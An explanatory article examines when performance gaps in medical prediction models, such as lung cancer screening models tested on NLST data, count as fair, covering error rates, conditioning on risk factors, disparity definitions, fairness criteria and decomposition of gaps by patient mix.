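# When Is a Performance Gap in a Medical Prediction Model Fair? Conditioning on Clinically Valid Risk Factors

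## Error rates, patient groups and the question a gap raises

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a person is to have or develop a disease, using information such as age, symptoms, blood tests or scans. Doctors use these estimates to help decide who needs further tests or treatment. The models often make more errors for one group of patients than for another, for instance for men than for women. This difference is called a performance gap, whether or not it is fair. Some gaps come from defects in the model or its data. Others may come from real medical differences between the groups. Researchers often try to tell the two apart by comparing only patients who share the same clinically valid risk factors, but they disagree about how much this comparison can settle about fairness.

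### From a risk score to a recommendation

Prediction models are plentiful. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, put the number at more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, although doctors routinely use very few of them. Many are regression equations. A logistic regression model, a common choice when the outcome is yes or no, multiplies each of the patient's characteristics by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum *s* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

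*p* = exp(*s*) / (1 + exp(*s*)), where *s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a characteristic of the patient, and each *b* is a weight that the developers estimated from the records of earlier patients. The Brock model, which estimates the chance that a spot on a lung scan is cancer, works this way. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) examines a version in which the weight for age is 0.0287 per year. Ten extra years therefore multiply the odds of cancer (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it) by about 1.33, if everything else stays the same. A deep learning model works from the image itself and has a very large number of weights. Both kinds of model output a number between 0 and 1, which is the patient's risk score.

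Turning a score into a recommendation requires choosing a decision threshold, the score at or above which the advice is to act. Gaur and colleagues give the example of the International Lung Screening Trial, whose protocol recommends a follow-up scan after three months for people with a Brock score of 6% or more, and after one or two years for people with lower scores. Patients with scores of 5.9% and 6.1% therefore receive different care, although their estimated risk is almost the same.

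Doctors who intervene when a patient's predicted risk reaches a threshold *t* accept up to (1 − *t*)/*t* needless interventions for each useful one. For this reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, not to optimise a statistic. Their example is a model for ovarian tumours, with a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery. At that threshold, up to nine women with benign tumours may have the larger operation for each woman with a malignant one. A threshold of 6% means accepting almost 16 needless interventions for each useful one, which is easier to defend when the intervention is an extra scan.

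### Lung cancer screening

Lung cancer causes more deaths than any other cancer, and it often produces no symptoms until it is advanced. Screening examines people who feel well to try to find cancers while surgeons can still remove them. The usual method is low-dose computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional picture of the chest from X-rays, at roughly a fifth of the radiation dose of an ordinary chest CT. Radiologists look for nodules, which are small spots in the lung tissue. Most nodules are harmless, such as lymph nodes or the remains of old inflammation, but larger ones are more likely to be cancer. Screening programmes concentrate on older people who have smoked heavily. They measure smoking in pack-years, which are packs a day multiplied by years of smoking, so a pack a day for 30 years is 30 pack-years.

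Much of the evidence comes from the US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST). *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (National Lung Screening Trial Research Team, 2011) reports its main results. Between 2002 and 2004, the investigators enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 at 33 medical centres. All had a smoking history of at least 30 pack-years and either still smoked or had quit within the previous 15 years. The investigators randomly assigned half to three yearly low-dose CT scans and half to three yearly chest X-rays. A CT scan counted as positive if it showed a nodule of at least 4 mm without calcium deposits, and radiologists could also count certain other abnormalities as positive.

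After a median follow-up of 6.5 years, the death rate from lung cancer was 247 per 100,000 person-years in the CT group and 309 in the X-ray group, a reduction of 20%. The trial prevented one lung cancer death for every 320 people who had CT screening. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, a review, reports a 24% reduction in the European NELSON trial. Take-up in the United States is still low but rising. Stempniak's *Nearly 25% of eligible Americans now screened for lung cancer* compares the current rate with 18.2% in 2022.

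NLST participants answered long questionnaires about their education, work, health and smoking, and the trial recorded who turned out to have cancer. Developers have trained AI models on the trial's scans, and other researchers have used the same records to look for performance gaps.

### Counting the errors

Church, Black and colleagues (2013), in *Results of initial low-dose computed tomographic screening for lung cancer*, published the full counts from the trial's first round of screening. Scaled down to 1,000 people who had a CT scan, and rounded to whole persons, they come to this:

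| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 10 (true positives) | 263 (false positives) | 273 |
| Negative scan | 1 (false negative) | 726 (true negatives) | 727 |
| Total | 11 | 989 | 1,000 |

Radiologists produced these results without an AI model, but the arithmetic is the same. The nodule's diameter served as a rough risk score, with 4 mm as the threshold.

Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease, here 11 in 1,000, or 1.1%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who get a positive result. The table gives 10 out of 11, and the unrounded counts are 270 out of 288, or 93.8%. The remaining 6.2% is the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who get a negative result, 726 out of 989, or 73.4%. The remaining 26.6% is the false positive rate.

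People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of positive results that are false. The false positive rate is the 263 false alarms divided by the 989 people without cancer, so a person without cancer has roughly a one in four chance of a false alarm from a scan. The share of positive results that are false is the same 263 divided by the 273 people with a positive scan, or about 96%. The remaining 4% or so is the positive predictive value, the chance that a person with a positive result has cancer.

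Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. In the ovarian tumour data of Van Calster and colleagues, the model had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 64% at the 10% threshold, not far from the NLST figures. Yet 72% of the women with a positive result had a malignant tumour, because prevalence in that dataset was 49%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In the first round of NLST, 3,642 people without cancer and 18 people with cancer had a largest nodule of 4 to 6 mm. If the radiologists had ignored nodules below 7 mm, they would have avoided most of those 3,642 false alarms but missed up to 18 more cancers. Specificity would have risen from 73% to about 87%, and sensitivity would have fallen from 94% to about 87%. The true changes would have been a little smaller, since some people with small nodules may have had other suspicious findings.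 A comparison of error rates between two groups therefore means little without the threshold.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a widely used measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It summarises a plot of sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They add that the value depends on patient mix, meaning how the patients are distributed over risk factors and severity of disease. The same model can therefore have different AUROCs in two hospitals or two groups of patients.

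The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If developers divided every score by 100, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the scores would be useless as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between scores and actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 6 in every 100 patients with a score of 6% have the disease. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. The ovarian tumour model had a high AUROC of 0.91, but the dataset contained 23% more malignant tumours than its scores implied.

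Riley and colleagues consider sensitivity and specificity less relevant for prediction models, because both measures require splitting patients into a high-risk and a low-risk group, which discards the rest of the information in the score. Fairness studies still use them often. Each measure corresponds to a particular harm, and a gap in either one shows which group bears more of that harm.

### What a false alarm and a missed cancer cost

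For most people, a false alarm in NLST led to more scans. Church and colleagues had follow-up records for 6,779 people with a positive first scan and no confirmed cancer. Of these, 73% had at least one further chest CT, about 2% had a bronchoscopy (a tube passed into the airways), and 90 people, or 1.3%, had surgery. Serious physical harm was rare. Over all three rounds, the trial's research team recorded complications after 61 of 17,053 false alarms, 12 of them major. Six people without cancer died within 60 days of an invasive procedure, but the investigators could not establish whether the procedures caused the deaths. These counts don't include anxiety, which *Effects of low-dose computed tomography on lung cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, lists among the consequences of false alarms.

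A missed cancer is much rarer than a false alarm and usually much worse. Among the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a positive CT scan in NLST, 52% were at stage IA, the earliest stage, and 13% were at stage IV, when the disease has spread to distant parts of the body. Among those diagnosed after a negative scan, 11% were at stage IA and 32% at stage IV. This difference probably overstates the harm done by the miss itself. Only 44 cancers were diagnosed after a negative scan, and about a third of them were small-cell cancers, an aggressive type that screening seldom finds early. Some of the 44 may not have been visible on the scan. Even so, a patient whose cancer is missed can lose the chance of early surgery, which is why doctors accept many false alarms for each cancer they find.

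### When the groups differ

Error rates also vary with the patients. In the first round of NLST, 24% of participants aged 55 to 59 had a positive scan, against 34% of those aged 70 to 74, and the great majority of positive results at any age were false alarms. If one group of patients is older than another, age may be a confounder, meaning a factor that differs between the groups and also affects the error rate, so that its effect can look like an effect of belonging to the group. Conditioning on age holds it constant, either by comparing people only with others of about the same age or by reweighting the groups so that their age distributions match.

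Gaur and colleagues tested three lung cancer models on NLST scans, with thresholds set to detect 90% of the cancers overall. All three models raised more false alarms for people who had not finished high school than for those who had. The people without a diploma were also older (70% were over 61, compared with 55% of graduates) and had larger nodules (71% had one of at least 6 mm, compared with 62% of graduates). Age and nodule size are both established risk factors for lung cancer, and a doctor would consider them in any patient. Given these differences, are the extra false alarms unfair to people without a diploma?

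## The argument that a clinically explained gap is fair

A common answer is that the extra false alarms are fair if they disappear when researchers compare people of the same age who have nodules of the same size. Behind this answer is an argument with three premises, in which *V* stands for a risk factor or a set of risk factors:

1. The performance gap between two groups disappears among patients who have the same value of *V*.
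2. *V* is a clinically valid risk factor.
3. A gap that arises only from clinically valid risk factors reflects the patients' needs and not their identity.

Therefore, the gap is not unfair.

The premises need different kinds of support. Researchers can check in the data whether a gap disappears, and medical studies can establish that age or nodule size is a valid risk factor. The claim about need and identity is a moral one, which data alone cannot settle.

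The argument also requires that a gap that disappears after conditioning on *V* arises only from *V*, but such a gap can have another cause. Suppose that people without a high school diploma mostly attended hospitals with older scanners, and that the older scanners caused the extra false alarms. If those hospitals also had older patients, comparing people of the same age would shrink the gap, even though age did not contribute to it.

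The word "need" is also ambiguous. People who get a false alarm do not have cancer, so in hindsight they did not need the follow-up scan. The argument works only if "need" is judged by what a doctor can tell at the time. A 70-year-old with a 9 mm nodule is more likely to have cancer than a 58-year-old with a 4 mm nodule, and a doctor would want to follow up the older patient more closely whether or not that patient finished school. On this reading, extra false alarms in an older group are a by-product of treating people according to their risk. If "need" instead means actual disease, nobody without cancer needs follow-up, and one group gets more unneeded follow-up than the other.

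### When the gap persists

People who use the test often also conclude that a gap is unfair if it persists among patients with the same *V*. This doesn't follow from the three premises, which describe one way for a gap to be fair but don't rule out others. The conclusion needs a further premise, that *V* includes every clinically relevant factor on which the groups differ.

An invented example shows what can go wrong when a researcher leaves out a clinically valid risk factor. Emphysema, a lung disease that often results from smoking, raises the risk of lung cancer. Suppose a model raises a false alarm for 40% of cancer-free people with emphysema and 20% of those without it, regardless of education. Among 65-year-olds with 8 mm nodules and no cancer, half of the people without a diploma have emphysema, compared with a quarter of the graduates. The false positive rate is then 30% for people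 without a diploma and 25% for graduates. A researcher who conditions only on age and nodule size will still find this gap of five percentage points and may call it unfair. The gap would disappear if the researcher also conditioned on emphysema.

Adding more factors makes this mistake less likely but risks the opposite one, adjusting away real unfairness. It also divides the patients into smaller subgroups, and a gap may seem to disappear only because each subgroup has too few patients to show it.

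### Need and difference in health care

Research on unequal treatment used clinical need to separate acceptable from unacceptable differences long before anyone applied the idea to AI models. An influential definition comes from *Unequal Treatment* (2003), a report that the US Congress requested from the Institute of Medicine. It defines a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of health care that is not due to "access-related factors or clinical needs, preferences, and appropriateness of intervention". If white patients have more heart operations than black patients because more white patients have blocked arteries, the difference is not a disparity under this definition.

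The committee distinguished disparities from discrimination. A disparity can come from doctors' prejudice, stereotyping or uncertainty, which the committee called discrimination, or from the way health systems operate, such as when hospitals lack interpreters. A difference that remains after adjustment for need is therefore a disparity whatever its cause. Separately, the committee judged the disparities it found to be unacceptable because many of them were associated with worse outcomes for patients.

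It also did much of the work that the converse argument requires. Before attributing differences in care to the health system or to doctors, it considered other explanations:

- Patients from minorities refused recommended treatment somewhat more often, but the difference was too small to account for the gap in treatment.
- White patients might have been receiving operations they did not need. Studies of heart care found that such overuse did not explain the gap either.
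- Some drugs work differently across populations, but these differences were small compared with the benefits that most treatments bring to everyone.

The committee gave the most weight to studies that measured disease severity by established clinical criteria. Researchers may still have left something out, but this evidence supports the conclusion much more strongly than a single adjusted comparison would.

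The committee accepted patients' preferences as a legitimate source of difference only when patients fully and accurately understood their options. If a doctor explains an operation badly and the patient declines it, the refusal may itself be part of the disparity. A factor that looks legitimate can therefore reflect unequal treatment.

Later researchers have changed the list of factors. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* (Choi, 2024) follows a line of work that adjusts for health but not for income, education or insurance, on the grounds that differences arising from these should count as part of the disparity. In 2003, by contrast, the committee also set aside differences due to access, because Congress had asked about differences that ability to pay and insurance could not explain.

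Choi's example is right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart to measure the pressure there. Among 5,380 intensive-care patients, 36.4% of the black patients and 38.3% of the white patients had the procedure. White patients tended to have lower blood pressure, which could be a medical reason for doing it more often, so Choi treats differences due to blood pressure as allowable. Adjusting for health alone is difficult because health is correlated with income and education, so reweighting the patients until both groups are equally healthy generally changes their incomes and education too. Choi's method corrects the weights so that each group keeps its own incomes, education and insurance, while black and white patients who are alike in these respects have the same distribution of health.

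These definitions concern the care that patients receive. *What's Fair Is… Fair?* (McCradden et al., 2023) applies a similar distinction to the performance of AI models. It presents JustEFAB, an ethical framework for developing and evaluating clinical machine learning. In JustEFAB, a performance gap is an ethically significant bias if it would lead to systematically different treatment of patients according to their identity and not their clinical need. Evaluators using the framework should control for confounding before they decide whether a gap is such a bias. This approach is close to the three-premise argument, but it also requires the gap to affect treatment, so a gap in a score that no doctor acts on would not qualify.

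JustEFAB uses colour blindness as an example. The common red-green form is inherited through the X chromosome and affects about 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent. If a screening test had a sensitivity and specificity of 95% in both sexes, 62% of the men it flagged would be colour blind, compared with only 9% of the women. This gap in positive predictive value comes entirely from a biological difference in how common the condition is.

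Few people would call that gap unfair to women, but this is an easy case. Sex is itself the risk factor, so medical need coincides with group identity, and the cause is genetic. Schooling is linked to lung cancer indirectly, through smoking, work, income and other factors, some of which may be unjust.

### Explained and justified

Computer scientists developed their own version of the argument while trying to remove discrimination from automated decisions. Early methods aimed to make the rate of favourable decisions equal for every group. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, objected that this overcorrects when part of the difference has an acceptable explanation. They illustrated the point with an imaginary university that has two programmes:

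| | Medicine: women | Medicine: men | Computer science: women | Computer science: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 320 (40%) |

Overall, the university accepts 36% of the men and 24% of the women. Within each programme it accepts both sexes at the same rate, and the overall difference arises because more women apply to medicine, which is harder to enter. Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude that there is no bad discrimination in this case. In general, they divide the total difference in acceptance rates into two parts:

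*D*(all) = *D*(explainable) + *D*(bad)

Any discrimination that the chosen factor does not explain counts as bad. This is the converse argument written as an equation, and it also assumes that nothing relevant is missing. Žliobaitė and colleagues state strong assumptions. One is that the law or an expert in the field has named the explanatory factor. Another is that the bad discrimination in the historical data comes directly from the use of the sensitive attribute, such as gender, and not from hidden proxies for it.

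Even under these assumptions, the gap can be divided in more than one way. In a second example, the university favours men by ten percentage points within each programme, accepting 25% of men and 15% of women in medicine, and 45% of men and 35% of women in computer science. The overall gap is 22 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues have to estimate what each programme's acceptance rate would have been without bias to work out how much of the gap the choice of programme explains. They use the average of the male and female rates, 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science, which makes 12 points explainable and 10 points bad. If they had used each programme's actual overall rate, 17% and 43%, about 16 points would have counted as explainable and 6 as bad. They reject this option because the low acceptance rate in medicine partly results from the bias against women, who make up most of its applicants.

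The imaginary university resembles the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants to its graduate programmes. A comparison within departments showed a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that were hard to enter. Žliobaitė and colleagues take this to show that there was no discrimination. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who published the original analysis in 1975, were more cautious. They found no general bias against women by the admissions committees, but thought that upbringing and earlier education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. The choice of department explained the gap but did not necessarily justify it. It may clear the committees of blame without clearing the education system or the university, which decided how many places each department had.

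Writers in this field sometimes pass over the distinction between explaining a difference and justifying it. In *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (2013), Kamiran and Žliobaitė write that some differences may be "explained by other factors and thus justified". That inference is only as strong as the case for accepting the factor as a justification. They do require the law or experts to specify which factors may serve as explanations, so the moral judgement is made before the calculation begins. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, also leave the choice to experts, and warn that decision makers who choose the factors themselves can manipulate the result.

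Under discrimination law, explaining a disparity is not enough to justify it. The UK's Equality Act 2010 makes a rule that applies to everyone but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage unlawful unless it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". US employment law has a similar test, which grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power*. An employer whose requirements disproportionately exclude a protected group must show that those requirements are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less discriminatory effect.

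*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) connects this tradition with computer science by dividing a person's characteristics into protected and legitimate ones. It describes a fairness criterion that compares groups only among people with the same legitimate characteristics. This criterion covers part of the legal test. It shows whether legitimate characteristics account for a difference, but not whether the decision maker could have achieved the same aim with less harm to the disadvantaged group. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, describe a broader gap between European non-discrimination law and technical measures of fairness.

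Education is not a protected characteristic under either country's law, but the legal question is still useful for lung screening. Suppose age and nodule size fully explain the extra false alarms among people without a diploma. A better model might find just as many cancers with fewer false alarms among older people with large nodules. If such a model were available and affordable, a hospital that kept the old one would have only a weak justification for the gap, even though age and nodule size explain it.

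### Equal decisions and equal error rates

The traditions described so far mostly compare decisions, such as who gets an operation or a university place, while a performance gap is a difference in errors. The two comparisons can give opposite answers, and writing them as formulas shows how they differ.

Let *A* be a patient's group, *Y* the true outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer), *R* the risk score, and *D* the resulting decision (1 if the model recommends follow-up). Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, define conditional statistical parity as equal decision rates among people who share certain legitimate risk factors. For two groups *a* and *b*, and every value *v* of the factors:

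*P*(*D* = 1 | *V* = *v*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*D* = 1 | *V* = *v*, *A* = *b*)

In bail decisions, for example, this criterion would require courts to detain black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates. The formula does not include the true outcome *Y*, so the criterion does not depend on whether the decisions are right or wrong.

Separation compares people with the same true outcome. It requires that, for every score *r* and each outcome *y*:

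*P*(*R* ≤ *r* | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*R* ≤ *r* | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *b*)

If separation holds, then sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in both groups at any common threshold. Conditional separation makes the same demand only of patients who also share the chosen risk factors:

*P*(*R* ≤ *r* | *Y* = *y*, *V* = *v*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*R* ≤ *r* | *Y* = *y*, *V* = *v*, *A* = *b*)

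The first premise of the argument is about this last formula, or a weaker version of it that covers a single threshold or one kind of error. The following invented figures show how it differs from conditional statistical parity. All the patients are the same age and have nodules of the same size, and each group contains 100 people:

| | People with cancer | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Total flagged |
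|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, group *a* | 10 | 9 (90%) | 31 of 90 (34%) | 40 |
| Model 1, group *b* | 10 | 5 (50%) | 35 of 90 (39%) | 40 |
| Model 2, group *a* | 20 | 18 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 |
| Model 2, group *b* | 10 | 9 (90%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 36 |

Model 1 recommends follow-up for 40 people in each group, so it satisfies conditional statistical parity, but it misses half of the cancers in group *b* and only a tenth of those in group *a*. An audit of decisions alone would not reveal this difference. Model 2 has equal error rates but flags more people in group *a*, because cancer is more common there even among people of the same age with the same nodule size. If the chosen factors captured all of the difference in cancer risk, equal error rates would lead to equal decision rates, but the converse would still not hold, as Model 1 shows.

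A model that uses only *V* always satisfies conditional separation, because patients with the same *V* get the same score in every group. A regression model will therefore pass whenever the researchers condition on all of its inputs. A model that assigned follow-up scans by postcode would also pass if the researchers treated postcode as *V*. In such cases, passing is not evidence of fairness, which depends on whether *V* is an acceptable basis for the decision.

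### The dispute over unequal error rates

The argument assumes that a raw gap in error rates is at least a reason for suspicion. Philosophers disagree about this, and much of their debate goes back to COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Defenders of the program replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that at each score, about the same percentage of black and white defendants went on to reoffend.

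Mathematicians and computer scientists then proved that if the outcome is more common in one group, a model cannot both be calibrated within each group and satisfy separation unless its predictions are perfect. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (Erman, Furendal and Möller, 2025) is part of a continuing debate about what this result means for avoiding discrimination in practice.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require equal error rates in the first place. In his thought experiment, each person receives a coin with a label that gives its true chance of landing heads, and is then sent at random to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads if the label is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. The program ignores the rooms and uses the best information there is, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Its error rates can still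 differ greatly between the rooms:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 people at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 people at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The error rates differ because Room B has more people whose coins are close to 50:50, and their results are harder to predict. Heads is equally common in both rooms, so a difference in prevalence can't be the reason. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves and do not prove unfairness. Of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, the predictions in this example satisfy only calibration within groups.

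If Hedden is right, a model can be fair even if its performance gap has not been explained, although he accepts that a gap may be some evidence that something is wrong. Conditioning could then be used to follow up that evidence. His example also supports the idea behind conditioning, because if the two rooms contained the same labels in different proportions, the gap would vanish among people with the same label. In his version, however, no label appears in both rooms, so people with the same label cannot be compared across rooms. Medical researchers face a similar problem when one group has hardly any patients of a certain age or disease severity.

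Hedden acknowledges that real groups differ from his rooms, because race and gender influence both people's characteristics and how they behave. *People Are Not Coins*, a reply that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarised, also argues that each label describes its own coin, whereas most models predict a person's outcome from data about other, similar people. For a medical model, those other people may be a poor guide to some groups of patients. A model trained mostly on graduates, for instance, might misjudge people without a diploma even if both groups had the same recorded risk factors. This problem does not arise in the coin example, because every label is correct.

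Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, defends comparing similar people. His doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, sets out the same approach, which uses a technique from causal research called matching. Researchers pair members of one group with members of the other who are alike in the relevant respects, then apply the fairness criteria to the matched people. Beigang argues that the criteria no longer conflict when applied this way. If the matching covers all the factors that make the outcome more common in one group, the outcome becomes equally common in both, which removes the mathematical obstacle to meeting the criteria together. This gives the first premise a philosophical basis because it treats the matched comparison as the one that matters for fairness. However, someone still has to decide which respects are relevant, and an unfair choice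 would make the matched comparison unfair too.

Another objection to demanding equal raw error rates is practical. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that the best way to equalize false positive rates is generally to set a different threshold for each group. In lung screening, this might mean recommending an early follow-up scan at a risk of 6% for graduates and 8% for people without a diploma. At a risk of 7%, a graduate would get the scan and a person without a diploma would not. False positive rates would be closer, but some people would be diagnosed later. Conditional statistical parity can cause similar harm, since its best thresholds depend on both the group and the risk factors. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that definitions of fairness based on error rates have deep statistical limitations, though it grants that reading unequal rates as a sign of a badly designed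 model or poor training data is understandable.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and he sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. If he is right, fairness does not require even calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that the debate is about the right thing. He writes that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people", and that judging algorithms' harms requires looking at the organisations that use them. Even if a lung screening model has the same false positive rate for patients with and without good insurance, a false alarm may mean one extra scan for a patient with good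 insurance, and a large bill or a wait of weeks for an appointment for a patient without it.

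## How patient mix produces unequal error rates, and when conditioning removes them

A model can treat patients with the same risk factors identically and still have a higher false alarm rate in one group than in another. This happens when false alarms are more common among certain patients, such as those with large nodules, and those patients make up a larger share of one group. We can use simple arithmetic to calculate how large this effect can be and how much of a gap remains when it is removed.

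### A group's error rate is a weighted average

A researcher who conditions on *V* divides the patients into strata, which are subgroups that share a value of *V*. Every cancer-free patient belongs to exactly one stratum, so the false alarms in a group are the sum of the false alarms in its strata. Dividing by the number of cancer-free patients in the group gives its false positive rate (FPR):

FPR(*a*) = Σ *P*(*V* = *v* | *Y* = 0, *A* = *a*) × *P*(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *V* = *v*, *A* = *a*)

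The sum runs over all values *v*. It shows that a group's false positive rate is a weighted average of its rates within strata, where each stratum's weight is its share of the group's cancer-free patients. Replacing *Y* = 0 with *Y* = 1 gives the formula for sensitivity, with weights based on the group's patients who have cancer.

In the following invented example, the model raises a false alarm for 5% of cancer-free patients with small nodules and 40% of those with large ones, whichever group they belong to:

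| | Group A: share of cancer-free patients | Group A: false positive rate | Group B: share of cancer-free patients | Group B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small nodules | 80% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Large nodules | 20% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 12% | 100% | 22.5% |

Among 1,000 cancer-free patients in each group, group A has 40 false alarms from small nodules and 80 from large ones, or 120 in total. Group B has 25 and 200, or 225 in total. The gap of 10.5 percentage points comes entirely from patient mix. If a researcher reweights group B so that 80% of its cancer-free patients have small nodules, its false alarm rate falls to 12%, the same as group A's.

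Patient mix can reverse a comparison. If the model had lower false positive rates for group B than for group A at both sizes, say 4% and 35%, group B's overall rate would be 19.5%, still above group A's 12%. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, describes the same problem with death rates. A rural district can have a higher death rate than an urban one, despite lower rates in every age class, because more of its people are old. The textbook corrects for this by applying each district's age-specific rates to one standard population.

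Equal overall rates can be just as misleading. If the false-alarm rates at the two nodule sizes were 10% and 50% in group A, and 5% and 31% in group B, both groups would have an overall rate of 18%. Conditioning on nodule size would reveal that group A has a much higher rate at each size.

### Dividing a gap between patient mix and unequal treatment

Now suppose the model raises a false alarm for 50% of group B's cancer-free patients with large nodules, while the other figures in the table stay the same. Group B's overall false-alarm rate rises to 27.5%, and the gap grows to 15.5 percentage points. Some of the gap comes from patient mix, and some from the groups' different false-alarm rates at the same nodule size.

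Demographers have long divided differences in this way. Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024), in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups*, set out a method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. It multiplies each difference in shares by the average of the two groups' rates, and each difference in rates by the average of their shares:

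- Patient mix: (50% − 80%) × 5% + (50% − 20%) × 45% = −1.5 + 13.5 = 12 points
- Unequal rates: (5% − 5%) × 65% + (50% − 40%) × 35% = 0 + 3.5 = 3.5 points

The two parts add up to 15.5 points. Riffe and colleagues warn against interpreting the separate terms of the mix part. Only their total, 12 points, has a clear meaning, because a group with a larger share of large nodules must have a smaller share of small ones. The −1.5 therefore doesn't mean that small nodules narrow the gap.

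The averages, or midpoint weights, are a convention. A researcher could instead ask what the gap would be if the model treated group B's patients as it treats group A's. That gap would be 10.5 points, all due to mix, which leaves 5 points for unequal rates, or 50 extra false alarms among 1,000 cancer-free people in group B. With group B's rates as the baseline, mix accounts for 13.5 points and unequal rates for 2. The midpoint method averages these two answers. Žliobaitė and colleagues faced the same choice with their imaginary university, and their "explainable" part is the mix part of this formula.

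The part of the gap that comes from unequal rates also depends on how many patients are in each stratum. In the example, this part is only 3.5 points, although the difference among patients with large nodules is 10 points. Riffe and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared the life expectancy of Spanish women and men at age 35. Women's advantage was 5.7 years among people with a primary education and 5.8 years among those with a secondary education. The primary-education group contributed 0.5 years to the overall gap and the secondary-education group contributed 2.7, because far fewer people had only a primary education.

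### Why the AUROC does not average over strata

Sensitivity and the false positive rate can be averaged over strata because each patient contributes one result, either right or wrong. The AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without. Many pairs contain patients from different strata, and averaging the within-stratum AUROCs leaves those pairs out.

Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the full formula, which they developed with credit and fraud models in mind:

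AUROC = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ* × AUROC*ᵢⱼ*

Here AUROC*ᵢⱼ* is the probability that a person in stratum *i* with the disease scores higher than a person in stratum *j* without it, and *wᵢⱼ* is the share of all pairs that are of this kind. Their toy dataset has three positive and three negative cases in two strata, which makes nine pairs. The model ranks both pairs correctly in one stratum and one of the two pairs correctly in the other, so the within-stratum AUROCs are 1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.75. It also ranks all five cross-stratum pairs correctly, so the overall AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

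Pairs of patients from different strata can produce an AUROC gap even if the model treats both groups alike. Suppose a model reports only whether a nodule is small or large, and 80% of cancers in both groups are in large nodules. Among cancer-free patients, 80% in group A have small nodules, compared with 50% in group B. If a tie counts as half a correct ranking, the AUROC is 0.80 in group A and 0.65 in group B. Within each nodule size, every patient has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 in both groups.

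Two methods remove this gap, but they give very different impressions of the model. Averaging the within-stratum AUROCs gives 0.5 for both groups, which makes the model look useless. Reweighting group B's cancer-free patients to match group A's mix, then recalculating the AUROC from all pairs, gives 0.80 for both.

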